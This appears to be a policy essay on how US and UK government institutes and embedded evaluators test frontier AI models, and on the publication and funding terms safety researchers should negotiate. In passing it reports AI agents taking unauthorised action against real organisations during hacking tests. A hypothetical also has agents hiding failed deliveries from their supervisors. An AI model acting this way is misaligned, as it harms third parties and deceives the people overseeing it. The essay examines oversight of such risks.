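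The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 helps explain this. According to NIST, the plan requires CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American systems, but NIST mentions no duty to publish the results. The June order may have stopped CAISI's planned reports on American models, or it may have stopped everything for a few weeks. Officials do not appear to have said which.

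CAISI still publishes some results for American models, as comparisons for the Chinese ones. The GLM-5.2 assessment used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code and measures how far it can turn the flaw into an attack. The American models scored highest: Mythos Preview 57 percent, GPT-5.5 41 and Opus 4.8 38, compared with 21 for GLM-5.2. But for this test CAISI had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

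The joint report *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives readers less information. Its text compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. In a simulated attack on a company's network, those models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, while Kimi K3 completed 17. The report makes clear that the simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

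Publishing only on Chinese models hurts CAISI's credibility even if every report is accurate. When CAISI publishes nothing on an American model, readers can't tell whether it found no serious problem, found one too dangerous to describe, or found one that would embarrass the company or the administration. They may also read the evaluations of Chinese models as advertising for American products. Lutnick's instruction to "enhance" American innovation encourages that reading, as does Budd's praise of CAISI for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. JASON's sponsors can also publish its findings selectively.

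The individual reports deserve more trust than the selection does. CAISI described its tests, gave margins of error and reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check its setup. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, other researchers can download it and repeat the public tests. The British institute tested it separately. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint report on Kimi K3, probably because the testers set it up differently. Outsiders can notice and question such a discrepancy only when both results are public.

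The two guidance documents raise fewer problems, because they contain no hidden results. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents break out of their limits. One is to share information about incidents publicly. After NIST's experience with the NSA over Dual EC, some cryptographers may be wary of anything the two agencies write together, but companies can read this advice and ignore what they think is wrong.

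CAISI is also developing its methods in the open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something. Researchers can criticize the method, but they won't be able to check whether CAISI followed it if CAISI tests an American model and keeps the result secret.

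### A company quotes an unpublished test

In mid-2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models over concerns about their hacking ability. It lifted the controls about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes no evaluation of those safeguards, so readers had only Anthropic's account of a government test. Anthropic may have described CAISI's view accurately, but readers couldn't see how long the researchers had tried to get past the safeguards, which dangerous subjects they had covered or whether they had also found weaknesses. "Extraordinarily strong" could mean that the safeguards stopped every attempt or only that they stopped more than other companies' safeguards did, which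 is an important difference for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The arrangement also gives companies more control over what the public hears. A company can quote a good result and keep quiet about a bad one, and CAISI can't easily disclose the bad one itself if officials have told it not to publish. In the 1969 antimissile debate, Sidney Drell could publicly correct officials who misreported his committee's advice, partly because he had a job at Stanford. CAISI's researchers work for the government and could risk their jobs by publicly contradicting a company without permission.

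The Commerce Department was also in an awkward position, because it imposed the export controls and runs CAISI, the laboratory whose tests Anthropic cited. Finding the safeguards weak would have supported the department's decision to impose the controls, so CAISI's favorable view seems more believable. But by the time the controls were lifted, the department may have wanted grounds to lift them. Publishing even a page of results would have let other researchers judge the safeguards.

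Such findings now have serious consequences. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. A company waiting for permission to sell a model has much more reason to argue with the testers, or appeal to their superiors, than it had when CAISI's reports were only informational.

### The government's case

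There are good reasons to keep some evaluations secret. A public list of which requests got past a model's safeguards would help people misuse that model. Attackers could use even a ranking of American models by the strength of their safeguards to choose which one to try first. The reported order to CAISI came as officials grew more worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic shared that worry and at first gave Mythos to only about 40 organizations.

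This is an argument for withholding details, or for waiting until a company has fixed a flaw, but not for withholding every result. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave the hacking scores of three American models without explaining how to carry out any of the attacks. The two flaws in OpenAI's agent became public after the company had fixed them, and the disclosure did no obvious harm.

Secret tests can also be better, because developers can train their models on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and its scores then become a poor measure of ability. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On CAISI's private test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 42 and 61 percent. The scores may be lower only because the private test is harder, but CAISI still had good reason not to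 rely on the public test alone.

Jake Taylor, who set up the center at NIST, instead wants the government to check powerful models against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret (*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, 2026). He thinks AI's abilities are growing much faster than anyone's capacity to check them, and points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that summer that their systems had hacked other organizations during tests. He now runs an AI company, so he may have a commercial interest in more testing. CAISI could combine the two positions by keeping the questions secret and publishing the scores, as it already does with its private test.

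The administration's best argument for involving the NSA is that the agency knows more than CAISI about how foreign governments break into computers. Even Budd called its expertise "world-class". A civilian laboratory could easily miss an attack that the NSA regularly sees, and classified tests let the agency use what it knows without revealing it.

The NSA, however, breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it. In April, Mitchell cited an Axios report that the agency was already using Mythos Preview. If the NSA helps to decide how dangerous a model is while depending on that model, it has a conflict of interest. It also decides which researchers can see the assessments. This doesn't mean its tests are wrong, but classified evaluations can't reassure people who don't trust the NSA the way CAISI's could.

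Closeness to the White House might also help CAISI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. With so little money, it will struggle to hire people whom AI companies also want. Some people told the AP that moving closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. PSAC's influence also depended on its access to the president.

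More money would not make CAISI's findings more believable to the public, though. CAISI would need to publish something that the White House or a large American company disliked. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's cuts to agencies, contradictory aims for AI and openness to outside interests had already undermined trust in its oversight. The Brennan Center often opposes this administration, but Budd, a Republican who supported the government's security aims, also wanted CAISI to publish.

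### Why does the British institute publish more?

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the government's science and technology department. It grew out of a task force whose advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA. Its staff work for ministers and, like CAISI, it has no power to make companies give it access to their models.

On February 14, 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. They also said it would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, the Home Office and other security bodies. Its work was broader than the new name suggested. Later that year, for example, it began a partnership with Google DeepMind that covers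 AI's effects on people's emotions and on the economy, as well as ways to monitor a model's reasoning.

UK AISI seems to have become more open after 2025, which suggests that working with security agencies did not make secrecy unavoidable. In 2024 it reported results for four large models without naming them, work it mentions in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In 2026 it published evaluations of named American models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested at hacking, and it was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute also tested specific skills on 95 smaller tasks at four levels of difficulty.

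In July, UK AISI also compared leading open-weight models with the best closed ones, drawing partly on internal tests from 2025. Releasing results later gives companies time to fix problems and still lets outsiders see the evidence.

The best evidence of the institute's candor is that it made its own mistake public. During a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reported that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute disclosed the incident on August 4 and said it was changing its procedures, even though the disclosure embarrassed both the institute and two companies whose cooperation it needs.

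British officials may also find it easier to be open than American officials. The companies that make GPT-5.5 and Mythos are American, so a bad result doesn't hurt a leading British company. The British government also hasn't used the institute's tests to decide whether those companies can export their models. CAISI's findings can affect American companies' sales and the president's policies, so powerful people have more reason to object to them.

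A critic could reasonably ask whether the institute would publish a finding that put a deal with an AI company at risk. The institute promised joint publications with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests. The British government has wider agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and ministers want those companies to invest in Britain. The August report suggests that the institute would publish at least some unwelcome findings, but the incident involved outside organizations and might have become public anyway.

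The institute's openness also depends on ministers, who could order it to stop publishing, as American officials reportedly ordered CAISI to. For now, the British government usually reveals more than the American government about how dangerous it thinks an American model is. But the British tests depend on American companies being willing to share their models, and the White House has already shown it is prepared to tell those companies who may use them.

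## What terms should AI safety researchers ask for?

CAISI's researchers are government employees, so they had no contract to invoke when officials reportedly told them to stop publishing. Outside researchers can negotiate with an agency, and they have the most influence before they sign, when the agency wants their help and they have not yet hired staff for the work. Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have been negotiating terms with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company and test its models. Those agreements show what terms a sponsor with secrets to protect will accept.

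### Before the work starts

Researchers should settle early who frames the question. Project Camelot's staff were to ask how governments could prevent revolutions, and NNSA asked JASON what else would be prudent besides making new plutonium pits. An agency might similarly ask a safety team how to make an AI targeting assistant more accurate, when the larger danger is that tired operators approve whatever it suggests. The team should ask for the right to challenge the question's assumptions and to print the agency's exact wording in its report. Challenging the assumptions takes time, and the agency may reasonably worry about paying for research it didn't order.

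One compromise is to let the sponsor choose the subject and the team choose the tests. OpenAI plans to do this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's plan for METR to look for misbehavior in one large training run and set its own priorities within it.

A sponsor that picks the research team can influence its findings without discussing them. The researchers' organization should therefore choose its own staff, and the agency should be able to object only on grounds of security or conflict of interest. OpenAI has roughly this power over Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff need OpenAI's approval to work there, and the company can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A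 security agency would have more control in practice, because it can refuse anyone a clearance and courts hardly ever review its reasons. The team could still ask for permission to report how many people the agency turned down.

Researchers can also bias a team by leaving out critics. In *Toward an Open Advisory System*, a chapter of their 1974 book, the physicists Primack and von Hippel argued that excluding people with strong public positions looks neutral but favors existing policy, because critics have to speak out to be heard while supporters can leave the talking to officials. Organizers usually found members by phoning colleagues, so Primack and von Hippel proposed that committees announce their task in magazines such as *Science* and invite suggestions. Including an outspoken opponent of military AI might slow a report, and the agency might fear leaks. But other researchers would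 have more reason to believe a favorable report if that opponent had signed it.

Everything the team publishes from the work should list the sponsor, the amount the team received and any limits on publication. This guards against the deception that discredited Project Camelot, though the team may lose collaborators who want nothing to do with the military. An intelligence agency may refuse because rivals who knew about the contract would learn what interests the agency. That can be a good reason for secrecy, but the team would then be publishing papers on AI risk, and perhaps commenting on the agency's policies, while hiding a relevant payment. Researchers who want the public's trust should turn down a contract they can't acknowledge.

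AI safety researchers should also limit how much of their income comes from one sponsor, because an organization that depends on a sponsor will find it hard to criticize that sponsor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the requirements for evaluators, who should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic has found this hard to arrange. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

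METR took no payment from Anthropic for a study that ended in October 2026, though it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could afford to forgo payment because it had other funding. That August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Any nonprofit's board can cap income from a single source without the agency's approval. A cap of a quarter of total income is arbitrary, but agreeing on it in advance makes tempting money easier to refuse. The cap limits the organization's growth. The agency has little reason to object unless the job is too large for a small contract.

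### What may researchers publish?

The US rule most favorable to researchers is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and an agency that needs to control them for security reasons must classify them. Congress can still restrict them by law, for example through export controls. The directive would cover a general study of why AI models deceive people, but probably not a test of the Navy's own AI system, because it excludes the development and use of products.

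Many defense contracts contain a much stricter standard clause, which bars the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the contract without the contracting officer's written approval. It exempts information that is already public and projects that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before publishing, but the clause sets no deadline for the officer to answer.

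Researchers doing unclassified work should therefore get the written determination before they sign. They give up some access by relying on the exception, which applies only to projects that involve no sensitive defense information. A team that wants to see how the agency's AI systems fail in use will usually have to accept review.

A clearance lets researchers read secret evidence, but they must sign a lifelong agreement to protect it. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit later writing on related subjects for review before they show it to anyone without a clearance. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. He had to give up his earnings from the book, although the government did not argue that it contained secrets. In 2021, a federal appeals court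 rejected a challenge from five former government employees who considered the review system vague and slow.

These duties could be a heavy burden for AI researchers, who often publish within weeks of finishing an experiment. Someone who has read secret reports on how models evade monitoring may have to submit later papers on that subject for government review, even papers based entirely on public work. An organization can limit the problem by clearing only a few people and keeping at least one senior researcher uncleared to speak for it. But that researcher can't judge the secret work, and the agency may want the best people cleared. An organization that stores secrets on its own premises also needs a facility clearance, which requires its top manager to hold a personal one. It can sometimes avoid this requirement by having staff do the secret work in the agency's offices.

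Any agency that shares secrets will demand prepublication review, so researchers should try to confine it to secrets. *Political Control Over Public Communications by Government Scientists*, an essay that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein co-wrote after running the White House office that reviews regulations, suggests useful rules. Officials may ask for advance notice of a finding that bears on policy and may delay its release up to a fixed limit. They may suggest clearer wording, but the scientists may reject changes that distort or suppress the science. The essay allows rare exceptions, such as for a finding that might cause unjustified alarm, and an agency could interpret that one very broadly.

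Sunstein and his co-author wrote about government employees, so outside researchers can reasonably ask for at least as much. They could ask for a decision within 30 days, written reasons for every cut and an appeal to someone outside the office that commissioned the study. For unclassified work, the contract could treat a missed deadline as approval. It can't do that for classified work, which stays classified even if the reviewer is late. Even a prompt review delays the research, and agencies may resist deadlines because they have few reviewers and can't take back a mistaken release.

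The contract should also guarantee an unclassified summary. Without one, researchers may be unable to show anyone their findings, as happened to the four JASON physicists who wrote a report against nuclear weapons. Recommending publication is not enough. A PSAC panel on underground nuclear tests asked for its report to be released, according to *Toward an Open Advisory System*. Officials kept it secret until three days before a 1969 test in the Aleutian Islands, when senators forced its release.

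The researchers should write the public summary themselves and include their reasoning and any dissent, because a conclusion alone has less effect. In March 1969, the *New York Times* accurately reported that a committee appointed by President Nixon disliked the supersonic airliner. Primack and von Hippel found that the public took little interest until the documents came out seven months later. An agency may object that an enemy could learn a system's weaknesses from a summary. The contract can let the agency remove those details, but not a conclusion that merely embarrasses it.

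### When researchers and the agency disagree

Officials gave misleading accounts of their advisers' findings on the supersonic airliner and the Safeguard antimissile system, and Garwin could not correct them without revealing confidential advice. A narrow clause would solve this by allowing the team to respond when an official publicly describes its findings. The team could say that the description is wrong and state its own conclusion in a short unclassified paragraph. It would probably lose some goodwill each time it did so.

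The agency might refuse to let the team issue public corrections because a correction could hint at secrets, or because it doesn't want a contractor contradicting the Secretary of Defense. The team could then ask it to promise not to use the team's name in public without permission. The agency would have little reason to refuse this if it wants analysis, but good reason if it mainly wants an endorsement, so its answer would suggest which it wants.

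Researchers who discover serious wrongdoing can use official whistleblower channels. Employees of defense contractors may report lawbreaking, gross waste or a substantial danger to public safety to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials, and their employer may not punish them for it. Under a separate procedure for intelligence agencies, an employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. Secrets must stay with people authorized to see them, and none of these laws protects someone who gives them to a reporter.

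Whistleblower laws are less useful to a researcher whose advice the agency has ignored. The procedure for intelligence whistleblowers excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so someone who thinks an agency relies too heavily on an AI model might not qualify. The laws also protect individual employees but not the organization's contract. In 1996, the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment limits the government's power to end a contract in retaliation for public criticism. But the contractor has to prove that motive, and a small nonprofit might not survive long enough to do so.

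The contract therefore needs its own channel for technical dissent. Team members should be able to attach dissenting opinions to the report, and the team should be able to send the full report to someone above the program it criticizes, such as the inspector general. Transluce has a similar right at OpenAI, where a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings and can be asked to consider disputes over access or redactions. An agency's program manager may resist such a clause because the report could reach the people who decide the program's budget.

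Finally, the team needs a way to leave the contract. Standard federal contracts let the government cancel at any time if it pays for finished work and reasonable closing costs. Many also let the agency extend the contract for further years without asking the contractor again. Contractors usually have no equal right to cancel and may have to pay if they don't finish.

Researchers should ask for the right to leave on 60 or 90 days' notice and to say publicly that they have left. Kistiakowsky quit government service quietly over the Vietnam barrier, so his departure did not warn anyone. The agency could fairly object that a team that quits halfway through a safety test may leave soldiers relying on an untested system. Allowing researchers to leave only at the end of a stage would address most of that concern, though it might keep them on a project for months after they had lost faith in it.

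### What have AI companies agreed to?

In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR "employee-like access" and compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there were six METR evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. Anthropic can still require redactions, which it describes as narrow. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

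METR's latest work, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended heavily on it. METR also disagreed with the company in public. It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

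A second METR report, published the same day, shows the limits of these rights. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check the estimate, although they do know that important evidence is missing, which JASON's readers usually can't learn.

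Britain's Parliament could not check it either. On December 4, the chair of a House of Commons committee noted that the company had declined to share the full version because it could help competitors (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, pointing out that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish evidence, but that a committee can still read it in private.

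On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's terms with Apollo are more specific than Anthropic's public description in that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo considers the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential, and calls it "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

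Other terms are more restrictive. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which in effect gives OpenAI a veto over publishing results on what may be the most important models. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that the company refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

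A security agency could give up its veto over unclassified findings, as Anthropic has with METR, but not over secrets, which the law requires it to protect. A short limit on publication delays would sometimes be dangerous, because an agency may need years to replace a vulnerable weapon, whereas a company may need a few weeks to fix a flaw in its model.

The terms on redaction are the best ones to copy. Primack and von Hippel's *Toward an Open Advisory System* quotes a 1972 executive order that already forbade officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. An agency that accepted Apollo's rule would therefore mostly be agreeing to follow a rule that already bound it. Researchers could also ask to evaluate the redactions. METR (2026) did this in a March review of an Anthropic report on the risk that a model would sabotage the company's work. It read the unredacted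 version and published its opinion of how much Anthropic had cut and whether the stated reasons were good. A reviewer with a security clearance could do the same for a secret report, although saying that a conclusion depends on redacted material may occasionally give an enemy information.

A security agency that falls out with a researcher can end their access, as an AI company can, but it can also revoke their clearance or ask prosecutors to bring charges. Researchers should get every promise written into the contract, because a friendly program manager usually has no authority to bind the government.

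### A $3 million offer

Suppose a nonprofit with an income of $4 million a year studies how AI agents escape human control. A defense agency offers it $3 million a year to test agents that will manage military supplies. The agency would then supply 43 percent of the nonprofit's $7 million income. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, the contract would pay for 12 more.

The nonprofit has $1.5 million in reserve. If it lost the contract and kept all its staff, it would be short $250,000 a month and run out of money in six months. Its director thinks finding a new funder would take about nine months. Under the agency's draft, either side can cancel on 30 days' notice, and the agency must approve every publication, with no deadline for its decision.

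| Version of the offer | Agency's share of income | Months from notice until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's draft | 43% | 7 |
| Six months' notice from the agency | 43% | 12 |
| Half the new staff on jobs that end with the contract | 43% | 13 |
| A $1 million contract | 20% | 19 |

A year later, the team finds that the agents sometimes hid failed deliveries from their human supervisors. An official then tells Congress that outside experts have found the system safe. Under the draft, the team can't correct him. It can resign, but it can't explain why. It would then have seven months to raise money, which it expects to take nine.

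If the nonprofit improves only the exit terms, it can leave safely but can't publicly correct the official's statement. It should accept that version only if it is content for all its advice to be confidential and the agency agrees not to use its name. If it improves only the publication terms, it can correct the official, but it would risk 12 jobs and perhaps the whole organization, so the director would be tempted to decide that "safe" was close enough. The nonprofit should accept the full contract only if it can both publish a correction and survive losing the money.

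The agency probably won't promise six months' notice, because its standard terms let it cancel at any time and it generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated. But the nonprofit can protect itself against sudden cancellation by taking a smaller contract or by hiring some people only for the length of the contract. It should therefore use its bargaining power on the publication terms, which only the agency can grant.

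### Do strict terms leave the advice to less careful people?

If careful researchers refuse a contract, the agency can hire a company that will accept any terms. The AI system will then go into use with worse testing, and soldiers or civilians may die as a result. Primack and von Hippel took a similar worry seriously in 1974, writing that an adviser who speaks out may fear that a "yes man" will replace him.

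This is a good argument for being flexible, but it assumes the agency would listen to the careful researchers. A leader of JASON's 1966 summer study resigned all his advisory posts after seeing what became of its work. "I was a dupe," he told Primack and von Hippel. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations inside AI companies may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Researchers could ask the agency to answer each recommendation in writing, so that they at least learn whether anyone is using their advice.

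How much a team concedes should depend on the work. If a secret AI system could soon cause serious harm, the team might reasonably agree not to publish a summary, provided that it can still dissent inside the government and is free to leave. It should not agree to hide its sponsor or let the agency rewrite its conclusions, because then even the officials who read the report could not rely on it.

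Researchers would also lose fewer contracts over their terms if they all asked for the same ones. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, for the minimum conditions of an evaluation, and Transluce will use it to report the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. A similar standard for government work would make it harder for an agency to choose whichever nonprofit asked for the least, but it wouldn't stop the agency from hiring a large defense contractor instead.

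### Can outsiders trust secret work at all?

Some critics would say that none of these terms can make secret work trustworthy to people who can't read it. Cotra (2026) makes a related argument about AI companies in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Outsiders can trust an inspector who applies a known test, as in a mature field, but AI safety has few such tests, so a secret finding depends heavily on the judgment of the people who made it.

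Good terms let outsiders learn who paid, what the agency asked and how much is missing. The critics are largely right that terms can't show outsiders whether the findings are correct. But good terms can still protect the researchers' reputations, because colleagues can see what the team agreed to do and that it was free to object.

Making less of the work secret would help more. In 1970, a Pentagon task force estimated that the government could cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. *Toward an Open Advisory System* proposed that Congress create an independent board with the power to rule on what should stay secret. The government set up a panel in 1995 to hear declassification appeals, but its members are officials, mostly from departments that classify documents. A board with outside members could settle a dispute over a summary without leaving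 the decision to the agency criticized in it.

Researchers can make their methods public without waiting for Congress. A team could develop its test on public AI models, publish the full results and invite other researchers to find mistakes. It could then run the same test on the secret system. Outsiders would still have to trust the team to report the secret result honestly, but they could judge for themselves whether the test was sound. This would work less well if the danger came from secret details, such as how a particular weapon uses the model's output.
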